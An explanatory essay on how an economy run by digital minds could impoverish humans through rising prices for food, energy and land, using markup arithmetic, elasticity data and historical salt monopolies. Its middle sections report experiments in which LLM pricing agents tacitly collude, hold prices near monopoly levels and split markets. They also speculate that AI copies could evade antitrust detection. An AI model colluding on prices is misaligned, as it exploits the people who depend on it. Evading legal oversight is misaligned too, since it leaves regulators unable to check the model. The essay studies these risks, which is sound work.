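# Price squeezes on food, energy and other necessities: how digital minds could drain human wealth without taking it

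## What human bodies need and how prices could drain human wealth

Biological humans need a continuing supply of food, water, heat and shelter to stay alive, and most pay someone else for them. A *price squeeze* is a lasting rise in the price of these necessities relative to human income and wealth. (In antitrust law, the same phrase refers to a firm squeezing a rival's profit margin.) In a future economy run mostly by artificial intelligence (AI), a price squeeze could cause people to lose what they own without anyone breaking a law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, and that necessities might become unaffordable even while total economic output grew.

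### Digital minds and digital majorities

Here, a *digital mind* is an AI system or an emulated brain (a working computer simulation of a human brain) that can own, buy and sell things. Software has no legal standing to do this today. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the private-law rights that corporations already have to make contracts, hold property and sue. It argues that this would make humans safer, because humans and AIs that can trade with each other have less reason to fight. A price squeeze is a risk that arises when they do trade peacefully and within the law.

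Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define digital minds more narrowly, as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The 67 experts they surveyed gave a median probability of 20 percent that such systems will exist by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans toward people who find digital minds likely or important. A price squeeze doesn't depend on subjective experience, because a system without it can still outbid a farmer for a field.

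A *digital majority* is a society in which digital minds outnumber biological humans and control most production. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how one could arise quickly. Software can be copied exactly wherever hardware is available, and firms can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. Digital minds would probably also need fewer resources to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1.

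Workers that cheap would also compete with humans for wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. In the model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same job, which is what those resources would be worth in their best other use. That value could be high or very low. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance that human wages fall below what a body needs at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are one person's guesses, and the longer-run one assumes that innovation eventually slows while land and energy stay scarce.

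If wages fell that far, people would have to live on what they own or on what others give them. *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, reproduces a passage in which he pictured most humans as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings." In the scenario considered here, humans hold good title to their savings, shares, houses and land. Digital minds run most of the farms, power stations, waterworks and building firms, and they have plenty of money. Courts enforce contracts for both sides.

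### What a body needs

A human being runs on about 100 watts, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, so eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts. A hundred watts is about 2,065 kilocalories of food a day, which agrees well with official minimums. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) defines a minimum dietary energy requirement, which Our World in Data's *Minimum dietary energy requirement* (2026) describes as the energy a lightly active person needs to stay at the lowest acceptable body weight for their height. National averages across ages and sexes fall roughly between 1,500 and 2,100 kilocalories a day on the scale of Our World in Data's *Minimum daily requirement of calories, 2021*. The world's food supply is well above this, at 2,960 kilocalories per person per day in 2019–2021 and 3,540 in Europe and North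 America, according to The Brussels Times' *3,540 calories*.

The 100-watt figure understates what a human needs, because people cannot eat electricity. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) puts world cropland at about 1,600 million hectares, or 0.19 hectares per person, which is a square about 44 meters on a side. Averaged over day and night, a plot that size receives about 340 kilowatts of sunlight (assuming roughly 180 watts per square meter), more than three thousand times what the body burns. Anyone who wanted the plot for solar panels would compare their value with the value of one person's crops. The 0.19 hectares is current use, not a biological minimum, and is down from 0.24 hectares in 2001, while the value of farm output per hectare rose by more than 60 percent over the same period.

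A person drinks only a few liters of water a day, but most of the water they depend on is used to grow their food. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports from an FAO study that agriculture takes 72 percent of global freshwater withdrawals. The minimum energy a household needs varies with climate. Someone in Lagos needs almost none for warmth, while someone in Winnipeg would die without heating in January. Nearly everyone needs some energy for cooking.

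A healthy diet costs about the same in rich and poor countries after adjusting for purchasing power, but it takes very different shares of people's income. The cheapest locally available diet that meets dietary guidelines cost a world average of 4.28 dollars per person per day in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026). In high-income economies it cost 4.20 dollars a day, or about 1,530 dollars a year, which is 3 percent of spending for someone with 50,000 dollars a year to spend. Actual grocery bills are higher, since few people in rich countries buy the cheapest adequate diet. In Africa the same kind of diet cost 4.41 dollars a day in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Four years to zero hunger deadline*. Someone living on 2.15 dollars a day, an older extreme-poverty line, could buy only about half of that diet even if they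 spent everything on it.

About 2.7 billion people cannot afford a healthy diet after covering their other basic needs. Most of them are not starving. They rely on cheap staples and do not eat much fruit, vegetables or dairy, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Healthy diet too expensive for one in three people globally*. A price squeeze would therefore worsen people's diets well before it left them without food, and it would affect poor people decades before rich people.

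### Relative prices

A squeeze is a rise in the price of necessities relative to what humans earn and own. This differs from general inflation. If bread, rents and share prices all double, a shareholder can buy as many loaves as before (someone holding cash cannot, which is a separate problem). If the price of bread doubles and share prices don't change, the shareholder can buy only half as many.

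Price alone is a poor guide to whether people can afford food, because rising costs don't squeeze people whose incomes rise faster. In low-income economies, according to the World Bank, the average cost of a healthy diet has fallen since its peak in 2023, but incomes were so low that 76.1 percent of people still could not afford it in 2025, barely fewer than the 77.5 percent in 2017. Worldwide, the cost rose from 2.94 dollars in 2017 to 4.28 in 2025, according to the European Commission's summary of the UN's food-security report, yet the number of people who could not afford a healthy diet fell by more than 108 million in the latest year.

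A price squeeze is a less familiar fear than seizure. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a human economy and an AI economy come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights and captures all physical capital. In a squeeze, property rights remain valid, but owners gradually sell their land and shares at the market price to pay for food. A squeeze also differs from taxation, because a state legally compels people to pay and owes them no particular good in exchange, whereas a buyer in a squeeze agrees to pay and receives the food. This makes a squeeze harder to challenge in court, since each sale looks like any other.

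The line between a price squeeze and an outright shortage is less clear. Kulveit and colleagues also consider an economy so oriented toward AI activity that firms stop maintaining the supply chains humans rely on. They expect this would appear first as rising costs and only later as goods that nobody sells at any price, so for a while a household could not tell it from a price squeeze. They also distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which humans stay rich in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which humans struggle to meet basic needs. A price squeeze is one way humans could go from the first to the second.

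### How long wealth lasts

Simple arithmetic can determine whether a fortune survives a squeeze. Suppose a person has wealth W, which earns a real (after general inflation) return r each year. Necessities cost c in the first year, and that cost rises at a real rate g each year. The person has no other income and buys nothing else.

If r is greater than g, the cost of all future necessities, discounted at the rate r, adds up to a finite sum:

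c / (r − g)

Wealth of at least that amount lasts forever. A smaller amount runs out eventually. If g equals or exceeds r, the sum has no limit and every finite fortune runs out. The time it takes, when spending flows continuously, is

T = ln(1 + (g − r)W/c) / (g − r)

or simply W/c years when the two rates are equal.

Suppose a person has 500,000 dollars earning 4 percent a year and spends 10,000 dollars on necessities in the first year. If the cost of necessities rises 2 percent a year, the sum required to cover them indefinitely is 10,000 dollars divided by the difference between the two rates, or 10,000 / 0.02 = 500,000 dollars, so the money is just enough. If the cost rises 6 percent a year, the money runs out in about 35 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for a fortune ten times as large.

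| Yearly rise in the cost of necessities | $500,000 lasts | $5,000,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | forever | forever |
| 3% | 69 years | forever |
| 4% | 50 years | 500 years |
| 6% | 35 years | 120 years |
| 8% | 27 years | 76 years |

Once costs outpace returns, the number of years a person's wealth lasts, T, grows only with the logarithm of that wealth. At 6 percent, being ten times richer makes it last only a little over three times as long.

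An owner who watched only the account balance would also miss the problem for years. In the 6 percent case, the balance rises for the first 14 years, to about 593,000 dollars, because the return at first exceeds the grocery bill. It then falls to zero over the next 20 or so years. By the last year, necessities cost 80,000 dollars, eight times what they did at the start.

A squeeze can do the same damage without a permanent gap in growth rates, which is a strong assumption. If the cost of necessities doubles once, to 20,000 dollars, and then rises at 2 percent again, the sum required rises to a million dollars, and 500,000 dollars again lasts about 35 years.

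The weak point of the calculation is r. If digital minds expanded the economy quickly, anyone holding a share of it might earn high returns, so fast growth alone does not determine whether r or g will be larger. Much depends on what people own. Landowners gain when land becomes more expensive, and someone who owns enough farmland to feed a household has little to fear from its price. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), a preprint whose AI-assisted proofs still await a final human check, models a version of this in which each person's access to a fixed resource is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the resource itself. The danger is greatest for people whose savings are in something else and for people who have already had to sell their land.

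### The argument in six premises

The case that digital minds could drain human wealth through prices needs all of the following to be true at once.

1. Humans must buy a minimum quantity of food, water, heat and living space.
2. Digital minds control the supply of these necessities, or bid against humans for the land, water and energy behind them.
3. The price of necessities can outrun the return on human wealth, by growing faster or by jumping far enough.
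4. Humans lack a cheap alternative source.
5. Sellers or rival bidders have reason to let prices rise.
6. No rule stops them.

The first premise is close to a biological fact, though the inputs needed to meet the minimum can shrink, as cropland per person has. The second is false today and would become true only with something like a digital majority. The third depends on r and g. The fourth depends on how society is arranged. At present yields, a fifth of a hectare per person would be enough for crops, but most people have neither the land nor the skill to farm it.

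The last two premises are the most open to dispute. Human needs would be tiny compared with the output of a large digital economy, and Shulman and Bostrom think that even 0.01 percent of all resources might leave people very well off. Yudkowsky replies to arguments of this kind that a powerful mind with no interest in humans would have no reason to give up even a small share of resources. As for rules, the humans who wanted one might not have the votes for it. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would give an "enormous supermajority" of digital minds control over transfer payments and the property system itself.

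Three mechanisms could push these prices up. In *monopoly pricing*, a seller without serious competitors charges more than its costs require, which is especially profitable when buyers can hardly cut back. In *hold-up*, a trading partner demands better terms once the other side depends on the relationship. The *rising opportunity cost of land and energy* doesn't require a powerful seller. If a growing digital population will pay more to use a field for computers than people will pay for its crops, food prices must rise until farming can match the offer. Monopoly pricing or hold-up would probably cause a jump in c, while competition for land could keep raising g for as long as the digital population kept growing.

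## Monopoly pricing of goods people cannot do without

A seller has *market power* when it can hold its price above cost without losing its customers to competitors. Its most profitable price depends on how much less people buy as the price rises. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage fall in quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. Demand is *inelastic* when the elasticity is below one. Sales then fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so buyers spend more in total. Food and heat are standard examples of goods with inelastic demand.

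### The markup rule

Suppose one firm sells all the bread in a town. Each loaf costs m to make and sells for p, and the townspeople buy q loaves, so the firm's profit is (p − m)q. If it raises the price slightly, it earns more on every loaf it still sells but loses the margin, p − m, on every loaf people stop buying. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss are equal. With e as the elasticity, this happens when

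(p − m) / p = 1 / e

A monopolist maximizes profit when its markup, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, half the price is markup, so bread sells for twice what it costs to make. At 1.25 it sells for five times its cost, and at 1.1 for eleven times.

The equation for a monopolist's most profitable price has no solution when the price elasticity of demand is below one. An elasticity of 0.3, for example, would require a markup of more than three times the price, but a markup can't exceed the price unless the cost of production is negative. As long as elasticity stays below one, every further price rise adds to profit.

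For example, suppose the town buys 1,000 loaves a day at 1 dollar each, a loaf costs 90 cents to make, and the elasticity is 0.3 at every price. Doubling the price cuts sales by about 19 percent, to 812 loaves, and raises revenue by about 62 percent, to 1,625 dollars. The firm also spends less on baking, so its daily profit rises from 100 dollars to about 893. At 10 dollars a loaf, the town still buys 501 loaves and spends five times as much as it did at 1 dollar. Governments that monopolized salt raised revenue the same way.

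A monopolist free to choose its price would therefore keep raising it until demand was no longer inelastic. If demand for food is inelastic at today's prices, competition or regulation must be holding those prices down, since a single seller of all food would already have raised them.

The price can't rise forever. Households that heat with gas can switch to electricity or wood, so the price of gas can't go far above the cost of switching unless the same seller controls the alternatives. People can grow some of their own food if they have land. High prices also attract rival sellers, but they need fields or power stations, and a monopolist that owns all the good sites can keep them out. A legal price ceiling would also stop the rise. If none of these works, the last limit is what buyers can pay. Once people spend everything they have on bread, doubling the price halves the number of loaves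 they can buy, so the seller's revenue stops growing.

### Measured elasticities

The largest body of evidence on household energy is *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2016), a statistical summary of 416 papers from 1990 to 2014. It includes nearly a thousand short-run estimates and as many long-run ones. The table gives the average elasticities and how much sellers' revenue would rise if the price doubled and the elasticity stayed constant.

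| | Short-run elasticity | Revenue if price doubles | Long-run elasticity | Revenue if price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All energy | 0.22 | +71% | 0.65 | +27% |
| Electricity | 0.21 | +73% | 0.69 | +24% |
| Natural gas | 0.22 | +72% | 0.85 | +11% |
| Heating oil | 0.26 | +67% | 0.76 | +18% |

The response is larger in the long run because people have time to insulate their houses or replace a boiler. It is still below one, so a seller of all energy would gain from a price rise even after everyone had adjusted. These averages may be too high, because researchers tend not to publish estimates that show little or no response. In the sample of Labandeira and colleagues, long-run estimates average 0.57 in peer-reviewed journals and 0.38 in working papers and reports. They also found that long-run elasticities fell after the 1973 oil crisis, which they attribute partly to people having already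 made the easier savings. People would therefore cut their energy use less in a second squeeze than in the first.

Estimates for food vary more, mostly because researchers usually measure one kind of food at a time. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, a survey of food policy research, summarizes Andreyeva and colleagues' review of 160 studies. In that summary, soft drinks were the category most responsive to price, with an average elasticity of 0.79, though single estimates ran from 0.13 to 3.18. Davies, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Food price elasticity estimates in Australia*, used household grocery records and found larger responses for drinks. A 10 percent price rise went with a 15 percent fall in demand for drinks without added sugar and a 12 percent fall for sugary ones.

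Demand for a single product can be elastic even though demand for food as a whole is not, because people can switch between foods but cannot stop eating. A monopolist of wheat would lose customers to rice and potatoes. For the arithmetic of the bread example to apply, a seller would need to control nearly all food, or at least all the cheap staples.

None of these figures applies to people close to the minimum they need to live, because studies measure responses to ordinary price changes among people who mostly have enough to eat, and who first cut waste and luxuries. Suppose someone has an income of 50,000 dollars a year and an adequate diet costs 1,530 dollars. If their demand for food had a constant elasticity of 0.3, the price would have to rise about 150-fold before food took their whole income, but by then they would be buying only 22 percent of an adequate diet, which is too little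 to live on. If they kept buying the full diet, they would run out of income when the price had risen about 33-fold.

Demand near the minimum would therefore probably have a different shape, with elasticity falling toward zero once only essential food was left and rising to one when the money ran out. Poor people would reach both points at much lower prices. *The role of food preferences in determining diet quality for Tanzanian consumers* reports that nutrient intake depends more strongly on total spending in poor households than in richer ones. A price rise reduces what a poor household can afford overall, so its nutrition may decline soon after prices start to climb, while a rich household pays more and eats as before.

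### Personal prices and access fees

A seller that charges everyone the same price has to choose between a low price that everyone can pay and a high price that only the rich can pay. Suppose that of 100 households, 90 can pay at most 5,000 dollars a year for food and 10 can pay at most 100,000. Before production costs, the seller collects 500,000 dollars if it charges 5,000. If it charges 100,000, it collects a million, but 90 households have nothing to eat. *Price discrimination*, which means charging different buyers different prices for the same good, lets the seller charge each household the most it can pay. It then collects 1.45 million dollars, and all 100 households can eat.

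Another method is a *two-part tariff*, a fixed fee for the right to buy plus a price per unit. Many electricity bills work this way. The seller can set the unit price at cost, so that people have no reason to cut back, and take its profit through the fee. The highest fee a buyer will accept depends on the buyer's *outside option*, which is what the buyer can get after refusing the seller's terms. If a year's food costs the seller $1,500 and a household could feed itself another way for $6,000, the fee can't exceed $4,500. If the household has no other way to eat, the fee can be everything it owns. In the extreme case, a person gives the seller all their assets in exchange for food for life.

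Such a deal would leave the person well fed but without property. It would also be hard to notice in statistics on hunger or output, because nobody would be consuming less. But the seller would need to know what each buyer could pay, which it might learn from bank records or purchase histories. It would also have to prevent resale, or households paying the low price would buy extra and sell it to rich neighbors. Full extraction is therefore more plausible for piped water and grid electricity, which are much harder to resell than grain.

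### Competition between sellers

This assumes a single seller, but a digital majority would contain many minds that could farm or generate power. If two bakers sell identical bread above cost, either can take every customer by charging a cent less, and the other can then do the same. The town's demand for bread stays inelastic, but each baker loses its customers if it charges more than the other. In the simplest model of price competition, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost.

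Two sellers may not be enough to hold prices down when sellers commit to quantities, as farmers do at planting time. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's standard model of that case, the markup with n equal sellers is 1/(ne) of the price, where e is the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.3, three sellers still have no reason to stop raising the price. Four would charge six times cost, and ten would charge one and a half times.

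Sellers could avoid competition by colluding. Suppose n sellers of identical goods split the monopoly profit equally, and any price cut ends the arrangement for good. A seller that cuts its price takes the whole profit once and then earns nothing. Staying in is worth more if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, and a hundred need 0.99. Minds that could see and answer each other's prices every minute would clear this bar easily. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar loses so little value in a minute that about ten million sellers could in principle hold the monopoly price.

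Sellers could do this, but that doesn't mean they would. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that this kind of theory shows which outcomes can last, but doesn't predict which of them real sellers will reach. Researchers have therefore put pricing software into simulated markets to see what happens.

### Experiments with pricing algorithms

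In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello reported an influential experiment using *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method in which software keeps a running estimate of what each action will eventually earn. After long training, the sellers kept prices above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several periods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) list reasons to doubt this would happen in real markets: the training is slow and costly, and competitors can easily exploit the resulting algorithm.

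Large language models (LLMs) don't need that training. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and left itself notes for the next period. Both were told to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and they could communicate only through their prices. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. With the version that stressed profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. With the version that mentioned gaining sales by undercutting, the average price was 1.69, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. A rerun in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit-stressing instructions gave an average price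 of 1.79.

Judging by their notes, the agents seemed to keep prices up partly to avoid a price war. To test this, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally.

The monopoly price in this market is only 31 percent above the competitive one because the simulated customers can choose to buy nothing. People have to buy food, so the same behavior by sellers could cost them far more. GPT-5.2 sellers set prices about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which is more informative for necessities than the percentage markup.

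Bichler and colleagues tested a market closer to one for necessities, in which buyers take a fixed quantity from the cheapest seller at any price up to a ceiling. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost, but LLM agents that saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price every period did not. With those agents, buyers kept only 15 percent of the surplus, which is the difference between the most they would pay and what the goods cost to make. When the agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, buyers kept 95 percent. In follow-up tests in a market with differentiated products, either hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the rise in prices.

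In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well collusion survives differences between sellers. They used the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers one feature at a time.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
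| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One LLM agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

If the last row holds generally, a market with dozens of independent digital farmers would be fairly safe. But experimental results differ on how many sellers it takes to prevent collusion. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four LLM sellers all settled at the price ceiling and stayed there. Five sellers might also learn to collude given more time, and digital minds would have years to learn.

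Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), LLM agents choosing how much of several goods to produce split the markets between them. If the goods were necessities, one seller could end up with the grain market and another with the heating fuel market, leaving customers no other supplier of either.

The main objection to all these experiments is that their markets are too simple, with a handful of sellers, no new firms entering, and buyers who never organize or bargain. Evidence from real markets is thin. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German gasoline stations by Assad and colleagues, in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. On the other hand, the sellers in most of these experiments couldn't talk to each other. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon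 Labs in which LLMs could communicate and did so to collude.

The experiments suggest that a few similar sellers are likely to collude when they can watch each other's prices. The evidence that many dissimilar sellers would collude is much weaker.

### Copies as competitors

A digital majority could include thousands of sellers but very few different minds, because software can be copied exactly. Whether copies would compete depends partly on what they want. If they all share one goal, and money in any copy's account serves it equally well, they gain nothing by undercutting each other. They would then set prices as a single firm would, without needing an agreement.

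If each copy wants profit for itself, it has the usual reason to undercut the others. But a copy about to cut its price can expect the others, working from the same data, to cut theirs at the same time, so it would gain no customers. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to hold the price, since one copy's cut doesn't cause the others to cut. The disagreement matters less when sellers compete every day, because the others can see a cut and match it.

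The closest test is *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which compares markets where every seller uses the same LLM with markets that mix models from different companies. Of the mixed markets, only the one where every seller used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In the mixed markets, sellers whose models were most prone to raising prices earned the smallest share of the resulting profit, so a seller can profit from undercutting the others without ending the collusion.

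Copies don't always collude. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents running on the same model as their rivals left buyers with 95 percent of the surplus. These agents couldn't see each other's prices, but they also differed in other ways from the agents that kept prices high, and in follow-up tests hiding prices alone did not bring prices down to the competitive level. Hiding rivals' prices might therefore give buyers some protection in a market full of copies, though probably not enough. It would not help against copies with a shared goal, which can charge the monopoly price without knowing anything about each other.

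Existing law would probably miss monopoly pricing by copies of the same digital mind. American antitrust law treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one firm, which cannot conspire with itself. But a thousand copies with separate owners would count as a thousand competitors, and if they arrived at the same high price without communicating, there would be no agreement to prosecute.

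## State monopolies on salt and other staples

Governments have run monopolies on necessities for more than two thousand years, most often on salt. People need a little salt to live, and before refrigeration they needed it to keep meat and fish from rotting. They had no good substitute, so they bought nearly as much when the price rose. Salt also comes from relatively few places, such as brine wells, salt lakes, mines and certain stretches of coast, so a government can guard them with a modest number of officials. Grain is just as necessary, but it grows around almost every village, so a government would have had to watch every field to monopolize it.

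### China

Around 117 BCE, Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty took over the production of salt and iron to pay for his wars against the Xiongnu, nomads to the north. Salt makers had to use state-supplied pans, and officials sold the salt. Anyone who boiled salt privately lost their equipment and had to wear an iron shackle on the left foot. No reliable figures survive for the markup or the monopoly's share of state revenue.

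In 81 BCE, after Wu's death, the court called in about sixty scholars to debate Sang Hongyang, the minister behind the monopolies. The scholars complained that salt and iron cost so much that some poor people plowed with wooden tools and ate their food unsalted. Sang replied that the revenue paid for defending the frontier, and that if the state gave up salt, a few powerful families would take over the trade and keep the profit. The government ended its monopoly on liquor but kept the one on salt, which lasted, with a short break, until 88 CE.

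The Tang dynasty revived the idea in 758, when a rebellion had cut off much of its land tax. Its new salt commission raised the price of a peck of salt from 10 coins to 110. Liu Yan, who soon took charge of the commission, left retail sales to private merchants. They bought salt in bulk at the saltworks, with the tax already in the price, so the government had to control only the regions that made salt. By the late 770s salt brought in about half of all state revenue.

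Later officials pushed the price as high as 370 coins, and merchants sometimes doubled it again. Some poor people in remote areas went without salt, and many others bought from smugglers, even though large-scale smuggling was punishable by death. In the 870s Huang Chao, who came from a family of salt smugglers, joined a rebellion that spread across the country and captured the capital. Famine and other taxes also drove the revolt, but smuggling had supplied some of its leaders and armed men. The dynasty never recovered and fell in 907. Later governments kept taxing salt in much the same way into the twentieth century.

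### France

The French salt tax, the *gabelle*, lasted from the fourteenth century until the Revolution. *Mapping the Grandes Gabelles in Early Modern France* (Davoine, Enguehard and colleagues, 2026) describes six regions with different rules. In the late eighteenth century, 49 kilograms of salt cost about 60 livres in the most heavily taxed region, which covered much of northern France. The same amount cost 2 livres in Brittany, which had kept its tax exemption when it joined France in 1532.

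In the high-tax region, production made up only 3 percent of the price of salt, transport 13 percent and tax the other 84 percent, according to *The Political Costs of Tax Enforcement* (Davoine, Enguehard and Kolesnikov, 2026). Buyers therefore paid about six times what it cost to make and deliver the salt. The tax supplied about 20 percent of state revenue at its peak in the seventeenth century and about 15 percent in the eighteenth. The crown leased the right to collect it to private investors, who paid 13.8 million livres a year under the lease of 1663 to 1672 and kept anything they collected above that.

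The law also required people in most of the high-tax region to buy about 3.5 kilograms of salt a year for everyone over the age of eight. Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini note in *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution* (2026) that this was close to an adult's yearly needs, and that people in low-tax regions used about the same amount.

People needed salt, but they could buy it from smugglers for less, so demand for the monopolist's salt was much more elastic than demand for salt in general. Along the borders where smuggling was most profitable, officials therefore forced households to buy legal salt. They delivered a fixed quantity on a set date and demanded payment, which turned the price into something close to a tax on each person.

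Smuggling flourished anyway. By one estimate that Davoine and colleagues cite, about 80 percent of the salt bought in Brittany was smuggled into neighboring provinces, and tax agents intercepted only a tenth of it. From 1704 armed smugglers could face execution for a first offense. But local judges disliked the tax and often avoided the harshest sentences, and some tax agents were smugglers themselves. The crown responded by setting up special courts, including ones at Reims in 1740 and Saumur in 1742, with judges it appointed and could remove. Officers received a bonus when a smuggler they had arrested was convicted. The special courts tried more than 30,000 smugglers before the Revolution.

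### Unrest along the French tax border

The salt tax border lets researchers compare nearby towns and villages that paid very different prices. Davoine and colleagues studied 12,762 municipalities within 50 kilometers of it, before and after the new courts opened. In the 1730s there were about 2 violent clashes over salt smuggling per thousand municipalities. The courts added about 39 per thousand in each later decade on the high-tax side, relative to the low-tax side, roughly a twentyfold increase from a very low starting rate.

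Some of that increase was almost automatic, since more arrests meant more smugglers resisting arrest. But clashes involving local people, who sometimes tried to free prisoners or attacked tax collectors, also rose sharply, while conflicts unrelated to smuggling did not.

The courts had no such effect where the price difference across the border was small. Davoine and colleagues use this to estimate the highest price the crown could have charged in the high-tax region without provoking these clashes. That price was 38 percent below the actual one and would have reduced salt revenue by only 13 percent. If legal sales had stayed the same, revenue would have fallen by more than a third, so the estimate presumably assumes that many people would have switched from smuggled to legal salt. The researchers treat the 13 percent as an upper limit on what the unrest cost the crown, because otherwise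 the crown would have cut the price. This assumes that the crown understood its danger, which is doubtful given the revolution of 1789.

Giommoni and colleagues compared riots in municipalities within about 25 kilometers of borders where the salt tax and internal customs duties changed together and indirect taxes jumped by about 60 percent. Between 1750 and 1789, being on the high-tax side increased the number of riots by 91 percent of the sample average. The effect was largest in the 1780s and disappeared after the National Assembly abolished both taxes in 1790. The increase came entirely from riots about taxes, with no difference in food or labor riots.

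People seem to have resented paying more than their neighbors, as well as the expense itself. The extra riots occurred only where the tax difference was above the median, and only where Enlightenment books sold well. When a summer was 10 percent hotter than usual, which hurt harvests, riots increased by about 10 percentage points more on the high-tax side.

Because two taxes changed at the same borders, the study can't show how much of the unrest was due to salt. The borders also sometimes followed boundaries between legal systems, courts or languages. Giommoni and colleagues left out each type of overlapping boundary in turn and got similar results, which makes those explanations less likely. Their study is a discussion paper and has not yet been peer reviewed.

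### British India and French Indochina

The East India Company took control of salt in Bengal in 1772, and the British government kept taxing salt after it took over from the Company in 1858. Tax rates differed between regions, so officials built the Inland Customs Line to keep cheap salt out of the high-tax areas. At its longest, it ran more than 4,000 kilometers, partly as a thick thorn hedge, and about 14,000 people worked on it.

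The government abandoned the line in 1879. By then it had leased the salt lake at Sambhar, in what is now Rajasthan, and made agreements with Indian princes that gave it control over salt production in their territories. It had also reduced tax differences between provinces. It could now collect the tax where the salt was made, without searching travelers hundreds of kilometers away.

Later tax cuts suggest that salt consumption depended little on price. Between 1903 and 1907 the government cut the tax from 2.5 rupees to 1 rupee per maund (about 37 kilograms). By 1908 people were buying about 25 percent more salt, partly because the population had grown, and the tax raised only about half as much as before.

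In 1930 India's salt tax stood at 1.25 rupees per maund. Mohandas Gandhi calculated that this was 24 times the cost of the salt at the works. The tax provided about 8 percent of the colonial government's tax revenue. Gandhi chose it as a target because even the poorest Indians paid it. He walked for 24 days to the coast at Dandi and broke the law by picking up salt there. Many others did the same, and the police arrested about 60,000 people that year. In 1931 the government agreed to let people near the coast collect salt for their own use, but it kept the tax until 1947, the year of independence.

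In French Indochina, Governor-General Paul Doumer expanded state monopolies on salt, alcohol and opium from 1897 to fund the colonial administration. The state bought salt from producers at a fixed price and resold it for several times as much. It also suppressed village distilling in favor of factory-made alcohol, and officials pressed villages to buy set quantities. Brittany had kept its salt cheap because its institutions could bargain with the king. The Vietnamese had very little power to bargain with Doumer, and humans outnumbered by digital minds might be in a similar position.

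### Limits on a digital seller

The gabelle was a heavy tax, but it took only part of what people earned. Davoine and colleagues put it at about 5 percent of an ordinary peasant household's income, and *Mapping the Grandes Gabelles* puts it at 6.4 percent of annual wages. Giommoni and colleagues cite an older estimate of 13 percent of household income. These amounts made people poorer every year, but they are much too small to show that a monopolist can exhaust its customers' wealth.

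Salt could carry such a large markup because it was so cheap without the tax, when it would have cost a typical household roughly 1 percent of its income. Bread took about half of many laborers' income, so they could not have paid even triple the price. For rich households today, basic food is closer to what salt was for French peasants, a small enough expense that a seller could raise the price a lot.

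Smuggling limited prices because cheap salt was available elsewhere and border guards were unreliable. A digital seller could track every shipment, and its inspectors would have no family ties to smugglers. If digital minds also controlled every source, there would be no cheap supply to smuggle, much as the British no longer needed the Inland Customs Line once they controlled salt production.

Food would be harder to control than salt, though. To stop people from growing their own, a seller would have to own nearly all the land or get a law passed against private gardens. Piped water and grid electricity are easier to control, since the seller can meter each household and cut it off. Smuggling would still be possible if some countries kept their own human-run farms and power stations.

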